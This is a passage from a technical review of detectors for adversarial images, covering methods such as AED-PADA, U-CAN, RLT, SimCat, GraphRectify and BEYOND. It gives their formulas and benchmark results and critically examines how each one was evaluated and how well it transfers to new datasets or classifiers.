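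The detector then trains on 5,000 clean images and 5,000 adversarial examples for each chosen attack. A mixed set of 5,000 clean images and 500 examples from each of the ten attacks represents attacks that may appear later. The detector has one classifier for each chosen attack. The training loss penalises wrong answers on the chosen attacks, differences between their features and those of the mixed set, and disagreement between the classifiers on the mixed set. The detector processes both the image and a filtered version that keeps mainly fine detail, where perturbations are easier to find.

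Peng and colleagues tested AED-PADA on seven attacks other than the three chosen for training, with changes of at most 2/255. Its average accuracy was 94.7% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The best of five earlier detectors averaged 87.9% when trained on one attack at a time and 92.7% when trained on the three chosen attacks, so training on more attacks closed much of its gap with AED-PADA. The comparison also favours AED-PADA somewhat, because its training includes examples from all ten attacks through the mixed set.

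Choosing attacks from different groups improved accuracy slightly. With ResNet-18, accuracy averaged 93.9% for combinations from different groups and 92.2% for combinations from the same group. With VGG-16, another common classifier, the averages were 87.8% and 87.5%. Using seven groups instead of three raised accuracy with ResNet-18 only from 94.7% to 95.0% and made the detector larger and slower.

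Training on additional attacks can even reduce accuracy. LID's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.4% to 76.7% when it was trained on the three chosen attacks. Peng and colleagues suggest this was partly because it had less training data. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, one earlier detector improved from 84.5% to 93.4% with the chosen attacks, but another fell from 86.2% to 67.9%. Developers should therefore compare the larger attack set with the best single attack before adopting the larger set.

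AED-PADA was also accurate at perturbation budgets it was not trained on. After training at 2/255, it was 89.9% accurate at 1/255 on CIFAR-10, where the five earlier detectors scored between 55% and 76%. At 8/255, it was 95.2% accurate.

Some individual results are weaker than the averages. Against SSA, an attack that varies the image's frequencies while computing the perturbation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.3% with ResNet-18 and only 65.8% with VGG-16. Some of the "unseen" test attacks are also variants of attacks used in training. APGD is a version of PGD, and VMI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM. All seven test attacks use gradients and limit the largest change to any colour value, so good results against them are weak evidence of how well a detector handles gradient-free attacks such as Square. Leaving a whole group of attacks out of training gives a harder and more informative validation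 test than leaving out one attack but training on its close variants.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* instead keeps a single training attack and looks for features that transfer better.

### U-CAN: separating the classes more sharply

Training a detector on clean data avoids having to choose an attack to train on. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, introduced one such detector, U-CAN, which makes the classifier's features easier to monitor. It needs the class labels of the clean images, although they call it unsupervised.

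U-CAN leaves the classifier frozen and attaches a small auxiliary network to each of several layers. Each network compresses the layer's output into a short vector and scales it to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a sphere. The network also learns a centre for each class on that sphere. Training moves each image's point towards the centre of its class and away from the other centres.

The training loss comes from ArcFace, a method for face recognition. In its standard form, the loss for an image of class y is

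L = −log [ exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s · cos θ_j) ) ],

where θ_j is the angle between the image's vector and the centre of class j, s is a scale factor and m is a margin. The margin makes the task deliberately harder. If an image lies 30° from its own centre, the cosine is 0.87. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, the loss treats it as 0.52, so training continues to pull the image closer even after the network classifies it correctly. The formula in Mizrahi and colleagues' paper puts s in front of each exponential instead, where it would cancel out, so anyone reimplementing U-CAN should use the standard form.

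Clean images then form tight groups with wide gaps between them. An attack that moves an image from one class to another has to shift its features across a gap, which is easier to notice than a small shift within a loose cloud of points. Another detector makes the final decision from these refined features. Mizrahi and colleagues tried two:

- **DKNN** compares the features at each layer with those of the most similar clean images.
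- **DNR** trains a classifier at several layers and rejects inputs for which their outputs do not fit together.

The main choice is which of the classifier's layers to use. Early layers often separate the classes poorly, but later ones may miss changes that occur earlier in the classifier. Mizrahi and colleagues score each layer on clean validation images by taking the average similarity to the correct class centre, subtracting the average similarity to the other centres and halving the result. They then choose a starting layer and use every layer from there on. For the same ResNet-50 design, the starting layer varied by dataset. It was layer 3 on a six-class subset of ImageNet, layer 5 on CIFAR-10 and layer 7 on Mammals, a set of 13,751 photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

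A score near zero means that the auxiliary network hasn't separated the classes, so its layer is unlikely to help. But a high score shows only that the network separates clean images well. The layer might still respond weakly to attacks, and only a test with adversarial examples can show whether it does.

The size of the compressed vectors is another choice. Mizrahi and colleagues set it once for each classifier design, at 512 numbers for ResNet-50, 256 for VGG-16 and 768 for ViT-B/16, a transformer. Larger vectors can preserve more detail but may lead to overfitting on a small dataset such as Mammals, which has about 300 images per class. Overfitting would likely show up as a layer score that is high on the training images and much lower on the validation images.

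### What U-CAN achieved

Mizrahi and colleagues tested the three classifier designs on the three datasets against PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, each at 8/255 and 16/255. They report F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are adversarial:

F1 = 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

If half the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 100%, so its F1 score is 66.7%. F1 scores near 66.7% are therefore poor, although they may not seem so.

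The table averages the six attack settings for DNR alone, for U-CAN combined with DNR, and for AEAE, a competing detector based on an autoencoder:

| Dataset and classifier | DNR | U-CAN with DNR | AEAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 83.0 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 73.1 | 80.5 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 67.3 | 96.3 | 98.9 |
| Mammals, ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Mammals, VGG-16 | 68.2 | 84.2 | 94.8 |
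| Mammals, ViT | 66.6 | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | 99.2 | 94.1 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet subset, VGG-16 | 98.7 | 88.9 | 83.6 |
| ImageNet subset, ViT | 66.4 | 96.9 | 87.2 |
| Average | 78.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

U-CAN has the highest average, but it leads AEAE by only about one point and does worse than AEAE in four of the nine rows. Its main benefit is consistency. It greatly improves DNR where DNR alone is hardly better than flagging everything, but makes it worse in the three cases where DNR already works very well. It therefore makes sense to measure how an existing detector performs alone before adding U-CAN.

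The F1 scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for each combination of detector, attack, budget, dataset and classifier. Choosing thresholds this way requires adversarial examples and knowledge of the attack, so a single threshold set in advance would probably give lower scores.

U-CAN with DNR averaged 70.0% against an attack designed to imitate the features of clean images, and DNR alone averaged 67.5%. Both are close to the 66.7% that a detector gets by flagging everything.

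### RLT: reconstructing earlier layers

Yun and colleagues' detector, RLT, checks for inconsistencies between the classifier's layers. It is based on the idea that an attack's effect on the features often grows sharply at a few layers rather than evenly. To test this, Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered versions across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. They used harmless changes such as crops, flips and noise to set limits on normal growth. Only 3.6% of harmlessly changed images exceeded the limit at one or more layers, compared with 87.5% of attacked images. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth in an attack's effect.

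A deployed detector can't make this comparison, because it doesn't have the clean original. RLT therefore trains small recovery networks on clean images to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last feature layer. If z_k is the output of layer k, z_L that of the last layer and R_k the recovery network for layer k, the reconstruction error is

e_k = ‖z_k − R_k(z_L)‖².

The recovery networks have learned how the layers relate to each other for clean images. An attack can disturb this relationship, which raises the error when the networks predict an earlier layer from the last one.

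The recovery score, RT, combines the size of the errors with how unevenly they are spread over the n reconstructed layers:

RT = [log n − H(p)] · log(mean of the e_k).

Here p is the softmax of the errors, a set of positive shares that add up to 1. H(p) is the entropy of these shares, which reaches its maximum, log n, when they are all equal. Errors of 3, 3 and 3 therefore give a score of 0. Errors of 1, 1 and 7 have the same mean, but the last gets nearly all the weight, and the score is about 1.17.

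The size of the errors contributes more to detection than their spread. On CIFAR-10, removing the size term lowered RT's average ROC-AUC from 0.96 to 0.86, while removing the entropy term lowered it by only 0.01.

Two choices affect this step:

- **The first layer to reconstruct.** Starting early covers more of the classifier, but the last layer may retain too little information to reconstruct early layers well. If one layer has a much larger error than the others even on clean validation images, it can dominate the score and hide an attack elsewhere.
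- **The size of the recovery networks.** Small networks may reconstruct clean images badly, while large ones may reproduce some of the attack's effects as well. On CIFAR-10, two-layer networks had a ROC-AUC 0.11 higher against Square than five-layer ones, but 0.02 lower against PGD. On CIFAR-100 with MobileNet, a compact classifier, reducing the width of the recovery networks from 64 to 2 cut the ROC-AUC against PGD from 0.97 to 0.88. With ResNet-110, even very narrow networks worked almost as well as wide ones.

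The network with the lowest reconstruction error on clean images may not be the best detector, so choosing the network's size also requires testing each candidate against a few different attacks.

### RLT: testing whether the output is stable

The recovery networks can't check the classifier's final output, because there is no later layer to reconstruct it from. RLT therefore adds a test called LT, which uses learned transformations to alter the image slightly and measures how much the prediction changes. Each transformation initially leaves the image unchanged. Training on clean images then adjusts it to alter the intermediate features while barely affecting the prediction.

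For each transformation, LT measures two changes. The prediction change, Δℓ, is the squared distance between the originally predicted class, treated as certain, and the probabilities for the transformed image. If the classifier first predicts "cat" and then gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, Δℓ is 0.02. If it gives cat 0.3 and dog 0.7, Δℓ is 0.98. The feature change, Δz, is the average squared change in the selected layers. The score is the average over all transformations of

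log(H · Δℓ + δ) − log(Δz + δ),

where H is the entropy of the original prediction, which is high when the classifier is unsure, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. A high score means that the prediction is unusually unstable for the size of the change in the features.

All three quantities are useful, but not against every attack. Removing the feature-change term lowered LT's ROC-AUC against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 0.996 to 0.50 (chance), but raised it slightly against C&W, from 0.97 to 0.99. A developer who tested only against C&W might therefore remove a term that is essential against AutoAttack.

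Yun and colleagues got almost the same average results with one transformation as with four, so one is a reasonable starting point. The choice of layers matters a little more. Using the same starting layer for RT and LT, rather than choosing the two separately, lowered the combined detector's average ROC-AUC by about 0.01, and by up to 0.04 against PGD. Finding the best pair of layers requires adversarial examples, even though training the detector does not.

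### RLT: combining the scores

RT and LT have different scales, so RLT converts each score to its rank among clean images and then to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution. A score at the middle of the clean range becomes 0, and one higher than 97.5% of clean scores becomes 1.96. The final score is the sum of the two squares:

RLT = RT_norm² + LT_norm².

If one test gives 1.96 and the other 0, the total is 3.84. Squaring also makes an unusually low score count as suspicious. This catches attacks that make an input look more regular than clean images, but it may add false alarms if clean inputs often score very low.

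Yun and colleagues use separate sets of clean images to train the networks and transformations, fit the ranks and set the threshold. In their main calibration test on CIFAR-10, they used 40,000 images for training and 5,000 for the ranks. If they had used the same images for both, the recovery networks would probably reconstruct those images better than new ones, so the detector would tend to flag new clean images as adversarial. This problem would show up as a false positive rate that is on target for the images used in fitting but too high for new ones.

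Combining the tests is usually safer than relying on one, because they have different weaknesses. Against Square on CIFAR-10, RT alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.85, LT alone 0.97 and the combination 0.96. Validation should therefore include all three scores for each attack, since the combined score can be good even when one test contributes little.

Validation should also include an attack that tries to lower the combined score while fooling the classifier. When Yun and colleagues ran one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, system robust accuracy was only 21–23%. Pairing RLT with an adversarially trained classifier raised it to about 93%. Developers who expect informed attackers should therefore test the detector together with the classifier it will protect.

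## Moving a trained detector to another dataset or classifier

Reusing a trained detector can avoid much of the work of building a new one, depending on how much of the detector has to change. Some tests apply a detector to new images unchanged, while others reset its threshold, adapt it to unlabelled images, or retrain a small part of it on a few labelled examples. A detector may also need to change when a new classifier replaces the old one on the same dataset, because many detectors take the classifier's features as input.

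### Training on one dataset and testing on another

DAMAD, the detector by Agarwal and colleagues, combines texture statistics computed from the outputs of a convolutional network with an autoencoder's embedding, the short list of numbers into which the autoencoder compresses an image. Texture statistics summarise fine patterns wherever they occur, so they should depend less on what the image shows than features trained to tell cats from dogs do. The tests used nearly 250,000 clean and adversarial images across six databases, three of which are collections of faces.

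*Image Transformation Based Defense Against Adversarial Perturbation* describes a related detector that combines two image transforms, and tests it on ImageNet objects and on faces. Detection accuracy was at least 84.2% on databases seen in training and at least 80.1% on unseen ones, which gives a rough idea of the accuracy lost in such a move. Both figures are minimums over several tests, so the loss in any single test could be larger or smaller than four percentage points. An accuracy of 80% is low for practical use. If half the test images were clean and the detector made equally many mistakes on clean and adversarial images, it would flag one clean image in five.

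Li, Angelov and Suri (2023) try to train a detector for new conditions, such as different datasets or attacks. They train its feature extractor or its final detection part together with a component already tuned for different domains.

A more recent test concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, which adds a sparse autoencoder to such a model. The autoencoder represents the model's internal outputs with 32,768 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. Developers train it on 500,000 general images, then choose the 256 features that respond more strongly to adversarial examples than to clean images in one dataset. SAEgis flags a new image if an unusually high number of these features are active.

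The experiments moved SAEgis between two sets of everyday images and one of medical images. They compared it with a simpler detector, the "dense baseline", which averages the model's ordinary internal outputs separately over clean and attacked images, then compares each new image with both averages. Both detectors worked very well on the dataset they were built from. On a new dataset, the dense baseline's precision fell from nearly 100% to about 70%, while the version of SAEgis that reads three layers kept both its precision and its detection rate above 90% in most cases. This is probably because the baseline's averages also depend on what the images show, so they change between photographs and scans.

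The precision figures can be converted into false positive rates. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial test images, a detection rate D and a false positive rate F give

precision = D / (D + F).

The experiments aimed for a false-positive rate (F) of 2%, which gives a precision of 98% if the detector catches every attack. A precision of 70% implies an F of 43% if it catches every attack, or 21% if it catches only half. Both are far above the target, so the threshold seems to have been set on the old dataset, which would make this direct transfer. SAEgis did much better, but its precision of 90% could still mean that it flagged 11% of clean images, more than five times the target.

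Other recent tests of "transfer" or "domain" changes vary the attack and keep the dataset the same. These include the 16 transfers in *FeatureLens* and the "domain" changes in the work of Peng and colleagues.

### Resetting only the threshold

The detector that Moitra and colleagues published in 2022 needs only a new threshold. It scores an image by its energy, the average size of the outputs of a network layer:

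E = (1 / chw) Σ |Z|,

where Z stands for the outputs of the layer, which has c channels of height h and width w. Outputs of 0.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 0 give an energy of 0.3. In an untrained network, clean and adversarial images have similar energies, so training has to separate them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a stand-in classifier on the dataset and attack it with PGD at 8/255. Its design differs from that of the protected classifier, which the detector never needs to access.
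2. Train the detector's first layer to give clean images an energy near 0.1 and adversarial examples one near 0.9.
3. Freeze that layer and train the second with targets of 0.1 and 1.3. Then freeze both and train the third with targets of 0.1 and 2.3.
4. Set the threshold so that 95% of a sample of 200 clean images have a lower energy in the last layer.

The loss is the squared difference between an image's energy and its target. In the first layer, an energy of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.09 for a clean image and 0.25 for an adversarial example.

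Training the layers one at a time preserves the existing separation between clean and adversarial energies and lets the next layer increase it. This matters most for weak attacks. When Moitra and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 images with PGD at 4/255, the gap between the energies grew with every layer. The trained detector amplifies small changes to its input, whereas a robust classifier should dampen them. Narrow layers separated the energies better than wide ones, so the best detector was very small.

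To move the detector from TinyImageNet to the CIFAR datasets, Moitra and colleagues repeated only the last step. They tested it with attacks made against a network other than the stand-in, and on CIFAR-100 it performed about as well as detectors trained on that dataset. Those detectors scored 0.96–0.98 against FGSM and against PGD at 4/255 and 8/255, but only 0.75–0.79 against C&W, Square and AutoAttack. A detector trained on 40% of TinyImageNet also transferred well, and one trained on CIFAR-100 worked reasonably well on TinyImageNet. Moitra and colleagues consider the 200 images necessary, but their main paper gives no results with the old threshold, so it isn't clear how much the new one helps.

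### What the energy detector's scores mean

The scores from Moitra and colleagues are not ordinary ROC-AUCs, because they change with the threshold. They may instead come from the formula

score = (1 + detection rate − FPR) / 2,

which is the area under a ROC curve drawn through a single threshold. This is an inference from the published numbers. With an FPR of 5%, perfect detection gives (1 + 1 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.975, which rounds to 0.98, the score at which most of the results peak. The formula would also explain why scores against strong attacks fall when the threshold is low. If the detector flags 10% of clean images, the score cannot exceed 0.95.

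The error figures with and without the detector offer a way to test this, because they show how many successful attacks the detector caught. These are the results on CIFAR-100 for an attacker who knows the classifier:

| Attack | Error without detector | Error with detector | Successful attacks caught | Score from the formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82% | 0% | 100% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
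| C&W | 100% | 39% | 61% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Square | 99% | 39% | 61% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| FAB | 99% | 92% | 7% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| PGD (ℓ2) | 95% | 19% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The formula comes close in every row except the last. It is also doubtful for C&W when the attacker doesn't know the classifier. In that case the detector reduced the error from 63% to 0%, but the published score was only 0.79. The two figures agree only if the detector missed every example that failed to fool the classifier, which seems unlikely. The formula is therefore plausible for most scores but not established. If it is right, scores of 0.75–0.79 correspond to detection rates of only 55–63%.

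The detector fails on FAB whether or not this reading is correct, because FAB's very small changes hardly raise the energy. It caught 7% of successful FAB examples, barely more than the 5% of clean images it was set to flag. Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem, because it would flag almost as many additional clean images as additional FAB examples.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

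In *DAD*, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) adapt a trained detector to a classifier whose training data are unavailable, for instance because they are private. The detector passes the classifier's logits, the class scores before conversion into probabilities, through three small layers. They first train it on an unrelated dataset with PGD examples. They then attach it to the new classifier, freeze the detector's last layer and train the other two on a mixture of clean and attacked images from the new dataset, without labels showing which images are attacked.

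The training loss is

L = L_ent − 0.8 · L_div + 0.3 · L_pseudo.

L_ent is the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, so reducing it pushes each one towards "clean" or "adversarial". On its own, this could lead the detector to give every image the same answer. L_div prevents that by measuring how evenly the predictions are divided between the two. If the detector gives half the images a 90% probability of being adversarial and the other half 10%, L_div is at its maximum of 0.69. If it gives all of them 10%, L_div falls to 0.33, although the individual predictions are just as confident. For L_pseudo, the method groups the images around a "clean" centre and an "adversarial" centre, gives each image the provisional label of the nearer centre, and trains the detector on those labels.

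The table shows results for several pairs of datasets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and IFGSM is the iterative version of FGSM. The TinyImageNet rows are for a ResNet-18 classifier.

| Old dataset | New dataset | Attack | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92.6% | 4.6% |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | IFGSM | 79.7% | 9.2% |
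| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 91.4% | 0.04% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 86.1% | 0.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 87.2% | 0.15% |
| TinyImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | AutoAttack | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | AutoAttack | 78.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | AutoAttack | 84.8% | 15.9% |

After adaptation, a detector first trained on handwritten digits did almost as well on CIFAR-10 photographs as one first trained on photographs. Attacks may affect the logits in much the same way whatever the images show, or the detector may learn most of what it needs during adaptation, so that the original training matters little. Testing the detector before adaptation and adapting another from random weights would help decide between these explanations, but the main results include neither test.

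It is also unclear which parts of the detector carry over. A TinyImageNet classifier produces 200 logits and a CIFAR-10 classifier produces 10, so the detector's first-layer weights don't fit the new classifier. The main paper does not explain how Nayak and colleagues handled this, so anyone reimplementing the method would have to find a solution.

A detector in use would probably perform worse than these figures suggest. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 ranges from 0.04% to 9.2% depending on the attack, even though the clean images are the same, which suggests that Nayak and colleagues adapted a separate detector to each attack. They also used the unlabelled test images for the adaptation rather than a separate sample.

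A more basic difficulty is that the method needs many adversarial examples. L_div pushes the detector towards an even split between clean and adversarial labels, which suits a test set with equal numbers of both. If only one input in a thousand were adversarial, L_div would push the detector towards flagging clean images. Developers could create a balanced set by attacking some of the new dataset's images themselves, but they would then know which images were adversarial and could use ordinary supervised training. The method is most useful when someone has a batch of inputs that contains many attacks but cannot tell which inputs they are.

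### Learning from a few labelled examples

*Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) introduced SimCat, which keeps a large feature network fixed and trains only a very small part for each dataset. The feature network is SimCLR, trained on ImageNet without class labels to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image and different features for different images. Moayeri and Feizi chose SimCLR because the distance between the features of a clean image and its attacked version correlates well (0.85) with how often people notice the change.

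SimCLR turns an image x into a vector φ(x) of 2,048 numbers. SimCat flags the image if

wᵀφ(x) + b > 0,

where w is a list of 2,048 weights and b is a constant. Training therefore has to find only 2,049 numbers. This is a convex problem, meaning that it has no misleading local solutions in which the training could get stuck.

The table gives detection accuracy in per cent. Each SVHN detector had to recognise one attack, while the ImageNet detector had to recognise eight.

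| Adversarial examples per attack | SVHN, PGD (ℓ∞) | SVHN, PGD (ℓ2) | ImageNet, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.3 | 63.3 | – |
| 5 | 82.5 | 71.9 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 88.5 | 75.0 | 71.5 |
| 25 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 74.3 |
| 50 | 94.2 | 85.7 | 76.5 |
| 100 | – | – | 79.2 |

The training sets contain as many clean images as adversarial ones, so five adversarial examples per attack means 10 images for an SVHN detector and 80 for an ImageNet detector. The abstract gives the accuracy on SVHN with five pairs as over 85%, but the detailed results give 82.5%.

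The choice of feature network made a large difference. With five examples of PGD (ℓ∞) on SVHN, the same kind of linear detector reached only 68.6% when its features came from a network trained on ImageNet with class labels. SimCat's features are therefore useful for SVHN's street numbers even though SimCLR learned them from ImageNet photographs.

However, only SimCat's feature network moves between datasets. Moayeri and Feizi retrained the rest of the detector, which is a small part, for each dataset, and this requires adversarial examples from that dataset. They did not test the weights trained on SVHN on ImageNet, or those trained on ImageNet on SVHN.

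When trained on only a few examples, the detector also remains vulnerable to attacks missing from its training. After training on 20 examples of each of seven attacks on ImageNet, it averaged 71.1% accuracy on the held-out eighth. When the held-out attack was C&W, accuracy was 51%, no better than chance. Under an adaptive attack, the detector recognised only 39% of adversarial examples. Moayeri and Feizi raised this detection rate to 72% by training the detector on such attacks, with almost no change in its accuracy on ordinary attacks.

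*MetaAdvDet* (2019) proposed a few-shot test of moving a trained detector to a new dataset. It trains a detector on adversarial images from MNIST, gives it a few examples from Fashion-MNIST and measures its accuracy there, then repeats the test in the opposite direction. Training includes all the attack types, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of changing the dataset. But both datasets contain 28×28 greyscale images, so good results would be little evidence that a detector could move from digits to colour photographs.

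### Replacing the classifier on the same dataset

Replacing the classifier changes the features that some detectors use as input. It also changes the attacks, because attackers now compute their perturbations against a different network.

A change in the attacks alone need not seriously hurt a detector. On CIFAR-100, Moitra and colleagues trained detectors on attacks against one network and tested them on attacks against others. Scores stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 for FGSM and for PGD at 4/255 and 8/255. Scores for the ℓ2 version of PGD varied more, from 0.83 to 0.98 depending on the pair of networks.

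*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a similar test, in which detectors trained on attacks against ResNet-18 had to detect attacks against FourierNet, a different kind of network. Its own detector was 95% accurate against C&W and 87% against Square, compared with 97.5% and 93.5% in another test with attacks against ResNet-18. An older detector, labelled "MD" and probably based on the Mahalanobis distance, fell from 88% to 51% against Square. The new detector's precision of 83% and detection rate of 93% against Square on FourierNet imply an FPR of about 19% if half the test images were clean.

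GraphRectify, a detector by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, takes features from four stages of the classifier's backbone and converts each set into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. A graph module compares the four nodes and combines information from similar ones. A small network then turns the result into a score.

When a new backbone replaces the old one, GraphRectify keeps the graph module and the scoring network frozen. It trains new layers to convert the new backbone's features into nodes, along with small networks called rectifiers that correct those nodes:

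corrected node = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u)).

Here v is the node from the new backbone, u is the node that the old backbone produces for the same image, and R is the rectifier. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction changes each number in the node by at most 0.1. Training uses labelled clean images and PGD examples made against the new classifier.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. On each, they moved the detector between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a compact network of a different family. The dataset stayed the same in every move, so the experiment did not test transfer between datasets.

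The tests covered every move with 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 100% of the training data and three random seeds, using four adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255. The table compares GraphRectify with a detector trained from scratch on the new backbone. Each figure is a ROC-AUC averaged over the moves, attacks and seeds.

| Share of training data | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, GraphRectify | STL-10, from scratch | STL-10, GraphRectify | SVHN, from scratch | SVHN, GraphRectify |
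|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.771 | 0.903 |
| 5% | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.802 | 0.758 | 0.838 | 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.916 | 0.943 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.947 |
| 25% | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.824 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.943 |
| 100% | 0.888 | 0.932 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.821 | 0.954 |

GraphRectify averaged 0.877 over the whole experiment, compared with 0.840 for training from scratch. Its advantage was largest for the move to MobileNetV2 (0.850 against 0.781). With 1% of the data, which is only about 90 images on STL-10, training from scratch was better on average (0.789 against 0.764). This is surprising, since reusing an old detector should help most when new data are scarce. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that there are too few images to fit the new layers and rectifiers reliably.

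Even the 1% setting uses more data than its 90 labelled training images. After each round of training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on up to 512 validation images and kept the best version, which someone with only 90 labelled images could not do.

The comparison at the other end of the table is weakened by the short training after the move. Each round used at most 2,560 images, and CIFAR-10 had five rounds, so neither detector could train on more than 12,800 of the 42,000 training images. This may explain why accuracy hardly improves beyond 25% of the data. The parts that GraphRectify reuses had already been trained for ten rounds on the old backbone, so a detector trained from scratch for longer might close some of the gap.

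The old detector failed without adaptation. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.299, meaning that adversarial examples usually scored lower than clean images. This may be partly because the attacks were designed to lower the detector's score. In the move to MobileNetV2, where the ROC-AUC was only 0.141, the layers that convert features into nodes also had random weights because the old ones did not fit.

Reusing the graph module alone did not beat training from scratch either. The average was 0.819 both without the rectifiers and when the rectifiers received zeros in place of the old backbone's nodes. GraphRectify's advantage depends on running both the old and new backbones on every image, which increases runtime. The advantage may come from two networks providing more information than one. Training a detector from scratch on the features of both backbones would test this.

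The adaptive attacks need a closer look for the same reason. To evade GraphRectify, an attacker has to consider how changing the image affects both backbones. GraphRectify blocks gradients through the old backbone during training, and the description of the attacks does not state whether they also block them. If so, the attacks are weaker against GraphRectify than against a detector that uses only the new backbone, and the ROC-AUCs overstate GraphRectify's advantage.

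## Building a detector on a general pretrained model or on fixed image statistics

A detector does not need a new network for each dataset if it uses one already trained on a wide range of images, or fixed statistics such as the amount of fine detail in an image. Developers still have to find out what scores ordinary inputs usually get, and some scores also depend on the classes that the protected classifier recognises. Most of these detectors therefore keep a part fitted to each dataset. That part ranges from ten averages to a whole encoder.

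### Checking the classifier's label with a second model

He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, introduced BEYOND, which compares an image with altered copies of itself. It uses a self-supervised encoder, which, like SimCat's feature network, learns without class labels. The detector works as follows:

1. Make 50 altered copies of the image, for instance by rotating it or shifting its colours.
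2. Pass the image and its copies through the encoder. A small classification head then gives each copy a class label, and a second head turns the image and each copy into a representation, a list of numbers.
3. Count the copies whose label matches the protected classifier's label for the original image.
4. Count the copies whose representation lies close to that of the original.
5. Flag the image if either count falls below its threshold.

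Suppose an attack makes the protected classifier label a cat as "dog". If the encoder still recognises a cat in most of the copies, few of their labels match "dog" and BEYOND flags the image. He and colleagues set both thresholds on clean images, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, so the detector needs no adversarial examples.

They support the second point with an approximate argument. Suppose the attack shifts the image's features by a vector a, and the features of an altered copy by a smaller vector b. The encoder gives a clean image and its copy almost the same features, so the attacked image and its copy are at least about ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ apart. If the shifts have lengths 5 and 2, that distance is at least about 3, compared with almost 0 between the clean image and its copy. The argument assumes that the attack strongly affects the encoder and that altering the image weakens the perturbation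 without changing what the image shows. Rotation suits photographs of animals, but it can turn a 6 into a 9, so different datasets may need different alterations.

These are the detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, for attackers who know the classifier but not the detector and have a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
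| PGD | 82.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| C&W | 91.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

He and colleagues used a separate encoder for each dataset, so their results do not show that one encoder can serve several. The encoders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from Solo-learn, a library of self-supervised models, and the one for ImageNet came from the SimSiam project. An encoder trained on CIFAR-10 is dataset-specific even if it was trained without labels.

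The classification head is also dataset-specific because it has to learn the protected classifier's classes from labelled clean images. With their heads, the encoders correctly classified 91% of clean images on CIFAR-10, but only 66% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on ImageNet. When the head often misclassifies clean images, fewer copies match the classifier's label, so the first count is less informative. Comparing representations needs no labels, so developers might be able to share that half of BEYOND across datasets by using a broad encoder. This is plausible because Moayeri and Feizi's ImageNet encoder also provided useful features for street numbers.

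BEYOND is much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. He et al. tested it with Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors. The system's robust accuracy was 88.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), but only 13.8% at 8/255. Using an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy at 8/255 to 94.5%.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use a simpler check that needs no altered copies. Their detector, PID, runs the image through the protected classifier and one auxiliary model. If the protected classifier gives image x the label y, the score is

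s(x) = 1 − g_y(x),

where g_y(x) is the probability that the auxiliary model gives to the same label. If both models recognise a cat and the auxiliary model gives "cat" 0.97, the score is 0.03. If an attack changes the classifier's label to "dog" and the auxiliary model gives "dog" 0.04, the score is 0.96.

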